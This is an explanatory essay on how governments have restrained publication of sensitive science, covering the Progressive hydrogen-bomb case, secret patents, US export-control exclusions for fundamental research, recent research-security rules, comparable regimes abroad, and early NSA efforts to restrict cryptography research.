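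White thought the newspapers might still be prosecuted. He recalled that Congress had refused in 1917 to let the president monitor the press, but that the same members seemed to have little doubt that a newspaper could be criminally charged for what it printed.

The Pentagon Papers were a historical study, so the justices did not have to consider how to treat technical instructions. That question reached the courts eight years later, in a case involving a small magazine in Wisconsin.

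### The hydrogen bomb article

In a hydrogen bomb, a fission bomb sets off the fusion of light elements, which can release far more energy. Exactly how the fission explosion ignites the fusion was among the government's most closely guarded secrets. Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, set out to explain it in *The Progressive*, a monthly political magazine. He had no security clearance. He read what was in print, toured weapons plants, interviewed people who knew the subject, and guessed the rest. He and his editors opposed the arms race and thought officials used secrecy to keep the public out of decisions about it.

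On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical accuracy. The department replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data. Officials offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could appear. The editors refused and said they would publish unless a court promptly stopped them. The government sued the next day. After the first judge withdrew, the case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary order on 9 March.

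Government lawyers admitted that some of the material was already public. They said that nobody had published the core of the article, and that even public facts can become secret when someone combines them. This resembles the rule that lets officials classify a collection of harmless items, except that here a private citizen had done the collecting. Bethe, whose own article the government had cut in 1950, gave evidence for the government. He stated that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the manuscript, and that he did not believe scientists outside the weapons programme knew it. Theodore Postol, one of the magazine's experts, argued the opposite, relying partly on an article by Bethe.

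The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent reader could find the same facts and that other countries had them or could get them. They also argued that the government was relying on conjecture and that the country was at peace.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) sided with the government. He found concepts in Morland's article that he could not find in public sources, and he found no correct public description of the kind of design used in American weapons. He also reasoned that Morland's success did not mean the answer was available to everyone, because reaching it took skill in knowing which facts mattered, asking the right questions and making the right guesses.

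Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it was not a do-it-yourself guide, since a bomb also needs a large industry and many capable scientists. As an example, he cited the French team whose neutron results had caused so much trouble in 1939. Their equation did not fully account for neutrons from one fission causing others, and by the account he relied on, no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. If experts could miss something so simple, a reader who was told the basic concept might save a lot of time. Warren added that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American success.

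Warren considered the Pentagon Papers case different for three reasons. Those documents described events from three to twenty years earlier, the government had shown little harm from publishing them beyond possible embarrassment, and no specific statute applied. Here the Atomic Energy Act forbade anyone to disclose Restricted Data "with reason to believe" that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Warren read "disclose" to include printing in a magazine. He thought publishing the design was comparable to publishing troop movements in wartime, and saw no reason why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy.

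He relied most on what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing publication might help bring about a thermonuclear war. On 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction, which holds until a full trial. As far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way.

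Warren's reasoning has weaknesses. Stewart had asked for damage that would surely and immediately follow, whereas Warren found that the article "could" speed up another country's programme, which would still take years and require a fission bomb first. His formal findings do call the damage direct and immediate, but that is hard to reconcile with his own account of the industry a country would need. Almost any technical article on nuclear weapons also carries some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, so if the disparity of risk always outweighs free speech, the heavy presumption would protect almost none of them. In Warren's defence, he was making a provisional ruling within weeks, on conflicting statements from distinguished physicists, and the government was asking him to stop only the technical passages.

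Warren had tried to avoid ruling. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, suggested that the two sides settle out of court. It warned that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might produce similar disputes. Warren offered to appoint five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge. The magazine refused. Its lawyer, Earl Munson, told the court that the editors would not compromise on press freedom, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press. Warren said he was disappointed, because the ruling "may well establish a dangerous precedent".

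### How the case ended

The order bound the magazine, its employees and its agents, but not other publications. In September 1979 the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin daily, printed a letter from a computer programmer who had followed the case and worked out essentially the same design. The government then dropped its lawsuit. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) without ruling on who was right. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November.

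Some lawyers read this case as a government victory that later events made moot. The only court to rule on the question upheld the Atomic Energy Act against a private citizen and kept the article out of print for about six months. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, says Warren's opinion is still a precedent for later decisions on classified information. Government lawyers can cite it, but a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, and this one was preliminary.

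The opposite reading is that the government lost, because it failed to keep the secret and dropped the case before an appeal court could rule that it had no right to try. Kraemer and Gostin write that the information was in the public domain all along, contrary to what Warren found.

The September letter supports that less strongly than it may seem to, because by then anyone following the lawsuit knew that the secret could be worked out from public sources, and could learn from the court papers which scientists thought so and why. Someone starting in September had an easier task than Morland. Still, Morland did it first, without secret documents, and a foreign weapons programme would have had better physicists and more time. It seems likely that an injunction could only have delayed the spread of this information, and that the government shortened the delay by bringing the case.

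The constitutional question is still open because it has rarely reached court. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* counts *The Progressive* as the only case in which the government took a noncompliant private party to court over Restricted Data. The Supreme Court has never decided whether information can be born secret in private hands, and it may not get many chances, because such cases tend to end once the information appears elsewhere. In a future case, the government would probably have its strongest argument against publication of a detailed, accurate and previously unpublished weapon design. Its argument would be much weaker against a general explanation, or against information covered by the civilian parts of the Restricted Data definition, such as the use of nuclear material to produce energy, where the harm is much less like the sinking of a troop ship.

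The law is clearer for people who have agreed to keep secrets. Kraemer and Gostin explain that the government can stop someone from revealing properly classified information they learned through a security clearance, even after they leave the job. Publishers who obtain such information lawfully are in a much stronger legal position. The two lawyers add that a request an editor can freely refuse does not violate the First Amendment, but a threat to prosecute might, even if the government never obtains a formal order. It is not obvious whether the commission's request to *Scientific American* amounted to a threat.

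### Secret patents

Congress has also given the government the power to keep a private inventor's patent application secret, and officials use it every year. The United States issued secrecy orders on patent applications during both world wars. In 1951 it was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan that would have automatically ended the wartime orders and released the inventions. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act to keep the inventions secret, and made the system permanent.

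The law requires a patent application to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it, so applications are an obvious place to look for dangerous knowledge. Patent office staff compare each one with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to the defence agencies. The most recent public list dates from 1971. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes its entries, which include chemical warfare agents but also solar generators, inflatable boats and noise devices for psychological warfare. The government keeps the current list secret, so inventors cannot check whether their work is on it.

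The mildest secrecy orders restrict exports but let the inventor discuss the invention within the country for legitimate business purposes. The strictest treat the application like any other classified document. Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission risks a fine of up to $10,000 and two years in prison.

The patent office reports the number of orders each year, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* collects the figures:

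| Fiscal year | Orders in force at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

The patent attorney Steve Hansen (2026) reports in *Your patent sucks* that 6,543 secrecy orders were in force in fiscal 2025, and that 18 new ones were imposed that year on private inventors, who were neither government employees nor contractors. Officials call orders on private inventors "John Doe" orders. The government issued 94 of them from 2020 to 2025, but the figures do not show how many of these, or of older ones, remain in force.

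Nearly all of the recent growth has therefore come from inventions in which the government was already involved. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 356 new orders in 2024, and 145 of the 356 were of the mild, export-only type. An inventor with no government connection has little reason to expect an order. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

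Only the few private orders raise a constitutional problem. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls them "constitutionally suspect" because they restrain the speech of a private citizen or business in advance. The Act's test, that disclosure would be "detrimental" to national security, is also much easier to meet than Stewart's. The government could reply that a patent is a privilege and that anyone who applies for one accepts the conditions. That would be a good reason to withhold the patent, but a weaker one for forbidding inventors to describe their own work to anyone, which they were free to do before they applied.

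No court has settled whether a government can make a private person's own idea secret. In 1978, secrecy orders on two encryption inventions caused a public outcry, and the government withdrew them before a judge could rule. Nestor argues that the system keeps the constitutional argument out of court. Inventors may not know why an agency objected, the government can invoke its privilege to withhold state secrets from a trial, and an inventor who waits until the order ends may no longer have standing to challenge it.

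Most lawsuits have sought compensation instead, and these are hard to win because an inventor has to prove losses from an invention that no customer or investor was allowed to see. A congressional report concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real". In a 1980 case summarised in Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a court agreed that lost financing and licensing could count as damage, but the inventor recovered nothing because the evidence was too speculative. Two inventors sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 the next year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

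Nestor also doubts that the orders work as well as they used to. American patent law gives inventors a grace period in which they can publish before applying, and reforms that took effect in 2013 widened it, especially for disclosures abroad. An order protects very little if the inventor has already described the invention in a conference talk. Since the Act affects only people who want patents, it is better at keeping defence contractors' inventions secret than at suppressing an outsider's dangerous discovery.

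### Punishing instructions after publication

Instructions for making an ordinary bomb aren't Restricted Data, and few people would try to patent them. Congress addressed such instructions in 1999 with a law on teaching or distributing weapons information, which carries a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. The law avoids the presumption against prior restraint because it punishes people after the fact and doesn't require them to seek permission first.

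To convict someone, prosecutors must prove either that they intended to help someone commit a federal crime of violence or that they knew a particular recipient planned one. A person who gives a private lesson or sends an email is more likely to know the recipient's plans than one who publishes. An author who publishes openly rarely knows what any one reader is planning, so prosecutors must normally prove the author's intent.

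That standard is much harder to meet than the Atomic Energy Act's, which required Warren to find only that the magazine had "reason to believe" its article would help a foreign country. He accepted that Morland and the editors were sincere, and called their effort to inform the public about nuclear weapons a "laudable crusade". The government would have had no case against them under a law that required criminal intent.

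## Why is most university research left open, in the United States and elsewhere?

Few university scientists have to deal with secrecy orders or the law on nuclear data. But the government funds much of their work, and it can attach conditions that it could not impose on other researchers. In the early 1980s, American officials considered using such conditions, together with export controls, to keep the Soviet Union from learning from American laboratories. In 1985 they decided instead that the government would either classify a piece of fundamental research or leave it unrestricted.

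### The dispute over Soviet gains

Many American officials believed that the Soviet Union had used American technology to build up its forces during the 1970s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025), senior officials wanted tighter controls on every way technology left the country, including journal papers and face-to-face conversations between scientists.

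Some agencies acted before the government had a settled policy. In 1980 the Commerce Department had the organisers of a conference on magnetic bubble memory, a way of storing computer data, withdraw invitations to scientists from communist countries. The next year the presidents of five leading universities warned the administration that officials were interpreting the export rules as giving them power to restrict research papers and sort students by nationality. In August 1982 the Defense Department objected to the programme of an optical engineering meeting in San Diego, and authors withdrew about a hundred unclassified papers.

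The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, helped pay for a National Academy of Sciences study of the problem. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, published *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually known as the Corson report, in 1982. The panel concluded that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

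This finding was probably right about the most damaging losses, but it is hard to know how complete it was, because intelligence agencies can trace a smuggled machine more easily than they can find out what a Soviet engineer learned from a journal.

The panel also favored openness for reasons that did not depend on how little had leaked. The National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* reprints a passage in which the panel added to the usual arguments for openness that the race to publish first makes scientists more creative. The panel thought the United States would be safer staying ahead of its rivals than trying to hide what it knew, and called this approach "security by accomplishment".

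The panel did accept that there was a narrow grey area between research that should be secret and research that should be free. It advised against any restriction on unclassified university work unless the technology met all four of these criteria:

- It is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
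- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other friendly countries that have it protect it equally well.

The last criterion rules out many restrictions, because restricting knowledge is pointless once a scientist in a country with looser controls can supply it. Google's quantum circuits would have failed this criterion, as Schrottenloher's work in France showed.

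The panel did not want the government to have a veto over publication, even in the grey area. It proposed that agencies use their contracts to keep citizens of designated countries from working directly on a project, but not to bar them from classrooms or university buildings. Researchers would send certain manuscripts to the funding agency and the journal at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to ask for changes. The university would keep the right to publish, and an agency that still objected could stop publication only by classifying the work.

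### Directive 189

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, in September 1985. The directive left out the grey area. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and excluded proprietary research, industrial development and production.

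Under the directive, the results of such research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research at a university or laboratory, the agency must classify it. The agency must consider whether to classify the research before making the award, and must review its awards periodically afterwards. It may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified research unless a statute provides for it.

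This leaves officials to choose between classifying research and leaving it open, which protects researchers in two ways. First, classification is inconvenient for the government too, since an official has to identify the expected damage and everyone on the project needs a clearance. Second, scientists usually learn before starting whether the work will be secret, and can turn the money down. Many universities refuse to do classified research on campus.

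The White House noted that Soviet-bloc intelligence services devoted a small but significant part of their effort to universities and federal laboratories, and it expected the problem to become more serious as universities worked more closely with industry. It accepted this risk because it considered American scientific leadership essential to military and economic security, and thought that leadership needed a free exchange of ideas.

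*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and the memorandum sent to the cabinet with it contained a loophole through which the administration could reassert control. The exception for statutes is wide, because Congress authorised export controls by statute. Stopping agencies from adding their own restrictions would have helped a laboratory with foreign students much less if export licensing had still applied in full. Universities therefore depend on two exclusions in the export rules themselves.

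### How the promise became export law

The first exclusion in the EAR is for unclassified information that is already public. Under section 734.7, *Published*, as in force in August 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, technology or software counts as published once anyone can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Authors can make it available through a library, an open conference, a subscription or a public website without asking permission first.

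The section also covers the period before publication. An author can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or other researchers doing fundamental research, in any country, provided the author intends it to become public if a journal or conference accepts it. Without this provision, an American might be free to publish a paper but need a licence to send it to a foreign journal. There are exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

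The fundamental research exclusion protects even unpublished results. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs the EAR, sets out the exclusion in section 734.8, *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Results fall outside export control if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. A professor can therefore discuss unpublished results with a foreign student without a licence. The exclusion is broader than Directive 189 because it also covers company laboratories and does not depend on federal funding.

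The State Department has separate and stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. These exempt information in the "public domain", which the Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines by listing channels such as bookshops, public libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. The list also includes public release in any form, but only after the responsible government department approves it, and fundamental research, but only at accredited American universities. A physicist at a company could therefore be exempt under the Commerce rules but not under the arms rules for otherwise similar work.

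### A foreign student, a sponsor and a paper

Suppose a company pays an American university to develop a heat-resistant coating for turbine blades, a kind of technology that the Commerce Department controls. The team includes a doctoral student from China and plans to publish a paper.

The company first sends the team its unpublished process data. The exclusion does not cover these data, because it applies to the results of the research, not to controlled technology that someone supplies for it. The University of Hawaii tells its researchers to distinguish "input data" from "output data" for this reason. If the company's data require a licence for China, showing them to the student is a deemed export. The team can get a licence, or keep the data from the student and still let the student see the results.

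The contract also lets the company read the paper before submission. This does no harm if the review is only meant to catch the company's own confidential data or to leave time for a patent application, as long as the patent review causes only a temporary delay.

The company's lawyers then add a clause barring the university from publishing without the company's written consent. The university loses the exclusion as soon as it accepts this restriction, even if the company never refuses consent, because the researchers are no longer free to publish. The coating results become subject to the EAR, and a professor may need a licence to explain them to the student in person. Berkeley Lab warns its staff about the same clause, and about agreeing to limit a research team by citizenship.

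A government sponsor can cause the same problem by reserving the right to refuse permission to publish, or by keeping foreigners off the project. A general reminder in the contract about export laws or the government's power to classify information does not count as a restriction.

The loss can be temporary. If the company gives up its veto, the results qualify again, and once the paper is public anyone can share it. The restriction therefore affects the student more than the paper, because the student may be shut out for a year from a project whose findings will eventually appear in a journal.

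As the example also shows, the exclusion oddly depends on what the researchers have signed and not on how dangerous the result is. A laboratory that has accepted no restrictions can share an alarming discovery, but it may need a licence to share even a minor improvement if it has carelessly signed a contract that contains them. This drawback is reasonable to accept because a university can apply the rule before it knows the results. But once the money has been awarded on open terms, officials have few ways to slow down a particular unclassified finding.

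### Deemed exports and sensitive labels

The attacks of September 2001 revived the dispute. Officials now worried about terrorists as well as rival states, and they looked for ways to limit unclassified research.

In 2004 inspectors general from several agencies concluded that enforcement of the rules on deemed exports had been ineffective. The Commerce Department asked for comments on tightening its rules and received more than 300. Many objected that nobody had systematic data to justify the changes, as the National Academies noted at the time. In July 2005 the Defense Department proposed that its contractors give foreign workers special badges and keep controlled information in separate work areas. The proposal did not mention the exemption for fundamental research.

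Commerce withdrew its proposals in 2006. One suggestion from the debate was to clear foreign students to use controlled equipment when they received their visas. The government, which has the intelligence files, would then have done the security check instead of the university. A related suggestion was to stop controlling any technology whose manual was already in a library or on the internet.

Federal agencies also had dozens of labels such as "sensitive but unclassified", some of which were based only on administrative practice. Penalties varied from agency to agency. The National Academies considered these labels far more troublesome than classification, which has fairly well-understood rules, and wanted a way to appeal against them. In 2010 President Obama ordered agencies to replace them with a single system called controlled unclassified information.

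The new system is tidier, but agencies can still use a label to restrict research, which Directive 189 reserved for classification. If an agency writes a label into a research contract and uses it to limit who may see the results, the university has accepted a restriction and loses the export exclusion. The agency has created a category between secret and open without showing the damage that disclosure would cause, as it would have to do to classify the results. A university can refuse such a clause, but it may not get the grant. It probably cannot enforce the directive in court either, because the directive is a presidential instruction to the executive branch.

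### The 2015 proposal on arms data

In June 2015 the State Department proposed a rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), that would have revised its definition of the public domain, along with several other definitions. The Export Law Blog noted with some sarcasm that the rule would finally have recognised posting on the internet as a way of making information public, more than twenty years after the web appeared.

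But technical data would not count as public unless the person who released them had first obtained approval from the State Department or another authorised agency. The law firm Jones Day's *Top Three Revisions to Key ITAR Definitions Proposed by Department of State* (2015) warned that releasing data without this approval would be an export violation. The proposal applied whether or not the government had paid for the work, so in principle it covered a private citizen writing about weapons at home.

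The State Department replied that the requirement was "not new" and only made an existing one more explicit. It had some basis for this, since the old definition already required approval for public release "in any form". But the entries for bookshops and libraries don't mention approval, and a reader of the old list could reasonably have thought that selling a book was enough. If the State Department was right, finding a book on missiles in a library doesn't show that it is legally public, because that depends on whether its author asked permission. A general requirement to seek approval before speaking is also a prior restraint, and unlike the order against *The Progressive*, it would not need a judge.

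The proposal never took effect. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016) adopted some of the other definitions and left the rest to later rules. The old list was still in place in February 2026, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website for importers and exporters. The original ambiguity therefore remains, because no entry on the list plainly covers weapons data posted online without approval.

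### Research security in 2025 and 2026

Recent American policy has mostly tried to control whom researchers work with. The Congressional Research Service traces the policy to concerns about China's recruitment of scientists abroad, and to a January 2021 presidential memorandum that required researchers to disclose more about their foreign ties. The Service contrasts this approach with classification and export control, which deal with the information itself.

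Congress has gone beyond disclosure requirements. According to the AAU, an association of research universities, the defence act for fiscal 2025 bars Defense Department funding for universities that do fundamental research with foreign institutions on a government list. The department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, began applying a funding bar in fiscal 2026. In January 2026 it also stopped fundamental research awards to listed Chinese military companies and ordered work on automated vetting, according to its announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW-Funded Research*.

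In August the Department of War ordered 30 universities to audit their foreign partnerships, most of them with Chinese institutions (Hollingsworth, 2026, *Pentagon pushes ‘zero tolerance’ audit on foreign university partnerships*). It gave them until the end of the month and made their eligibility for future research money depend on ending problematic partnerships. By October universities were cutting ties (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*).

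On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a broader rule. It would stop researchers from using federal awards for any collaboration with a wide range of countries unless a law or a political appointee allowed it. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, cites a former White House science official who thought the wording might cover even allies, because the United States had placed semiconductor export restrictions on 17 EU countries. The proposal had drawn nearly 300,000 comments by the closing date. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that in September the Senate passed a funding bill that would keep the office from finalising or enforcing the rule until 11 December.

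Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argued that the proposal would disqualify federally funded work from the fundamental research exclusion. The EAR partly supports this argument, because it counts limits on who may take part in research as a specific national security control. But the same passage restores the exclusion once the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. A team that obeyed the rule could therefore probably still publish its results without a licence. The greater risk is that university lawyers would not want to rely on this reading, and would keep foreigners off projects to be safe.

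The NSF planned a similar but narrower ban. In July it announced that from fiscal 2027 its grants could not pay for research with listed foreign entities, which include some Chinese universities, according to the American Institute of Physics policy newsletter *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026). *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that by December the NSF had dropped some of its most controversial proposals, but research groups still feared that the remaining limits would discourage useful collaborations.

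Other measures affect publication directly. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *US Researchers Face New Limits On Publishing With Foreign Collaborators* quotes a *Science* report in which researchers said that parts of the National Institutes of Health, the main funder of medical research, were privately telling grantees to ask permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution. Grantees were told to ask even if all the work had taken place in the United States. NASA reportedly told some grantees that papers with co-authors in China might have broken its rules.

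It is unclear how much such limits improve security. Removing a Chinese co-author does not keep the results from China if the paper will be published anyway, but it does deny that person early access and the tacit knowledge that comes from working together, which may be more valuable than the paper. The harm to research is easier to document. Britta Glennon, who studies international scientific collaboration at the Wharton School, told R&D World that a sizeable body of work finds that losing a collaborator permanently hurts a researcher's productivity.

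### Does Directive 189 still stand?

The directive appears to remain in force, as there is no public sign that any president has revoked it. The government reaffirmed it in November 2001, and the Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2025 that its framework "has largely persisted". The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, says that American research "remains open and is more secure" after the measures that began in 2021.

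JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded in 2024 that the directive's principles were still valid, but it also listed worrying changes since 1985. Commercial technology now matters more to armies, academic research is closer to commercial products, and China is a stronger technological competitor. The Corson panel found that universities leaked little, but it was studying the Soviet Union, whose scientists had little contact with American laboratories. Its finding is weak evidence about China, because Chinese students and co-authors have worked in those laboratories.

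The newer restrictions are also hard to square with the directive's wording, which protects the "conduct" of unclassified research as well as its reporting. A ban on working with certain colleagues seems to be a restriction on conduct. The directive's exception for statutes covers bans that Congress imposed, such as the defence funding bar. An agency that adds a similar condition to its grants on its own initiative has a weaker case, although it could argue that its general legal power to set grant terms is enough. Requiring permission for a foreign co-author is even harder to reconcile with the commitment not to restrict reporting. The directive therefore still offers good protection against an agency that wants to suppress an unclassified result, but it protects the international teams that often produce such results rather poorly.

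### Research exemptions in other countries

Other governments exempt research from export control too, but they draw the line in different places.

| Jurisdiction | What the rules leave open | Who decides, or has to prove it | Can publishing be an offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Published information, and basic or applied research free of restrictions | The university judges for itself; a criminal conviction requires proof of a wilful violation | Generally not for dual-use technology; disputed for arms data |
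| United Kingdom | Ordinary scientific communication and publication | A minister must find a restriction necessary | Only if an order validly restricts it |
| European Union | Public information and basic scientific research | The exporter relies on the exemption; national authorities and courts interpret it | Possibly, if sending or posting the material is an unlicensed export |
| Australia | Fundamental research, under the 2024 offences | The defendant must point to evidence that an exemption applies | Yes, for listed military technology without approval |
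| Japan | Basic science and transfers made in order to publish | The government must designate an invention before secrecy applies | Yes, for a designated invention |
| China | Whatever officials have not made secret or restricted | State bodies decide what is secret | Yes, for state secrets |

Section 8 of Britain's Export Control Act 2002 is the closest statutory equivalent to Directive 189. It bars ministers from using export control orders to regulate communication in the ordinary course of scientific research, or to regulate making information generally available to the public, unless the interference is necessary and goes no further than it has to. Unlike a directive, which an American president can revoke alone, section 8 can be removed only by an Act of Parliament. But the minister decides what is necessary, so the section's strength depends on how closely a court would examine that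 decision.

The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation exempts information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which it defines as work done principally to gain new knowledge and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. The British rules use much the same definition. Both are narrower than the American exclusion, which also covers applied research. The turbine coating project would qualify in the United States if the team were free to publish, but probably not in Germany or Britain, because a better turbine blade is a practical aim.

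The public domain exemption applies once a European team has published its paper, but the position before publication is less clear. The exemption covers information that someone has already made available, and the regulation, unlike the American rules, has no express provision for manuscripts on their way to a journal. In 2012, Dutch officials required an export licence for a bird flu paper. The regulation also treats making controlled technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, so even uploading a file might require a licence. National governments enforce the regulation and set the penalties, and they may decide similar cases differently.

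Australia's Defence Trade Controls Act 2012 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to publish technology from the military part of the government's control list without approval. Publishing listed dual-use technology does not require a permit, but the defence minister can forbid it if it would harm security, defence or international relations. Directive 189 was meant to deny American agencies this sort of general power over unclassified research.

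In 2024 Australia made it an offence to give listed technology to certain foreigners inside the country, a transfer much like a deemed export. Universities had objected that this would hamper ordinary research, and Parliament exempted fundamental research from the new offences. The Australian definition of fundamental research resembles the American one, covering basic and applied work that the researchers intend to publish and that is free of security restrictions. A defendant who relies on an exemption must point to some evidence for it, and the prosecution must then disprove it, so laboratories have a reason to keep good records.

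Japan abolished its secret patents after the Second World War, but since May 2024 its patent office has screened applications in 25 technical fields and passed those that raise concerns to the Cabinet Office for a security review. The government warns applicants before it designates an invention as secret, and they can withdraw their applications. After designation, disclosing the invention without permission can bring up to two years in prison, and the government must compensate the owner for losses. Japan's export rules exempt technology sent abroad in order to make it public, including journal manuscripts.

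In China officials have much more discretion. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the subjects that can be secret and requires institutions to review information before releasing it. The secrecy authorities decide unclear cases. Disclosing a state secret is a crime, and in serious cases this includes negligent disclosure. Separate rules ban or license the export of listed technologies through trade, investment or technical cooperation, so they mainly cover transfers to particular recipients rather than publication.

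Chinese scientists still publish a very large number of papers in international journals. Most of their work is open in practice, as most American research is, but if an official decides that a particular result should not be open, they have no equivalent of section 8 or Directive 189 to cite.

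## Why did governments try to hold back cryptography, and why did they largely stop?

For most of the twentieth century, governments did nearly all serious work on codes. In the United States, this was mainly the job of the NSA, which reads foreign communications and protects American ones. In the 1970s, scientists at Stanford and MIT began publishing original cryptographic research, some of it funded by federal grants. The NSA wanted cryptography exempted from the usual openness of university research, and it tried several ways to achieve this.

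### Secret messages between strangers

Before 1976, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key by some safe route. An army could send keys by courier, but a bank couldn't easily do that for a million customers. Encryption was therefore useful mostly to governments, which were also its main buyers.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key while someone listened to everything they said. A toy version starts with two numbers that anyone may know, 5 and 23. Alice picks a secret number, 3. She raises 5 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and announces the remainder, 10. Bob picks 7, does the same and announces 17. Alice then raises Bob's 17 to the power of 3, and Bob raises Alice's 10 to the power of 7. When they divide by 23, both get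 a remainder of 14, which they use as their key.

An eavesdropper who heard 10 and 17 would have to work out which powers of 5 produced them. Trial and error is enough for numbers this small, but nobody has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised RSA, in which each user publishes a key for encrypting messages and keeps secret the key for decrypting them. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. They offered their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it, according to a history in Stanford's magazine by Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

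British government cryptographers had already discovered both methods in the early 1970s, as Bomgardner recounts in *Non-Secret Encryption*, an article from the NSA's history centre. Britain kept this secret until 1997. The NSA had considered the idea classified, so secrecy gave the two governments a lead of about three years.

The NSA had two fears, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Foreign governments might learn that their codes were weak and switch to better ones, and academics might publish principles that American code machines relied on. The second fear was serious because such machines stay in service for decades. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, noted that some machines then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the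 NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

Hellman thought that the spread of computers had created a need for commercial encryption that hadn't existed in the 1940s. This puzzled Admiral Bobby Inman, who took over the NSA in July 1977, because as far as he knew, the only buyers other than governments were drug dealers.

### Grants, a letter and two secrecy orders

The NSA had some early success in limiting the strength of a technical standard. In the mid-1970s the government was adopting an IBM design, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), for its own unclassified data, and banks later used it widely. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. The NSA wanted keys of 48 bits instead of 64, and it settled with IBM on 56. That was probably enough to stop a business rival but not a government with a large budget.

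The NSA had less success with research grants. In April 1977 two of its officials told the NSF that a presidential directive gave the NSA control over cryptographic work. The NSF had already checked and been told that no such directive covered research. It agreed only to let the NSA comment on the technical quality of proposals. Even this was of limited use, because the NSA had already approved the proposal for the grant that funded RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the proposal's wording was too general for anyone to "spot the threat".

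In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's papers, received a letter from one of its members, Joseph Meyer. He warned that publishing on cryptography without government approval could break arms export law, because encryption devices were on the Munitions List, the official list of weapons and military equipment. Meyer gave only a home address, but *Science* magazine found that he worked for the NSA. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the warning as unofficial, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted alone. But others at the agency had been considering using the arms rules the same way.

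Hellman was due to present work with two students at an IEEE symposium that October. He had earlier asked the NSA which topics to avoid, but its staff would not tell him. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal but warned Hellman that the university could not go to jail for him if a court disagreed. Hellman gave the students' talks himself, because a professor would be easier to defend in court, while the students stood on stage, and none of the three was prosecuted.

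The Justice Department undermined Meyer's argument in May 1978, when it advised the White House that the arms rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get approval before disclosing cryptographic ideas they had developed privately. It added that a narrower review system with proper safeguards might be acceptable. A House subcommittee first made the opinion public in February 1980.

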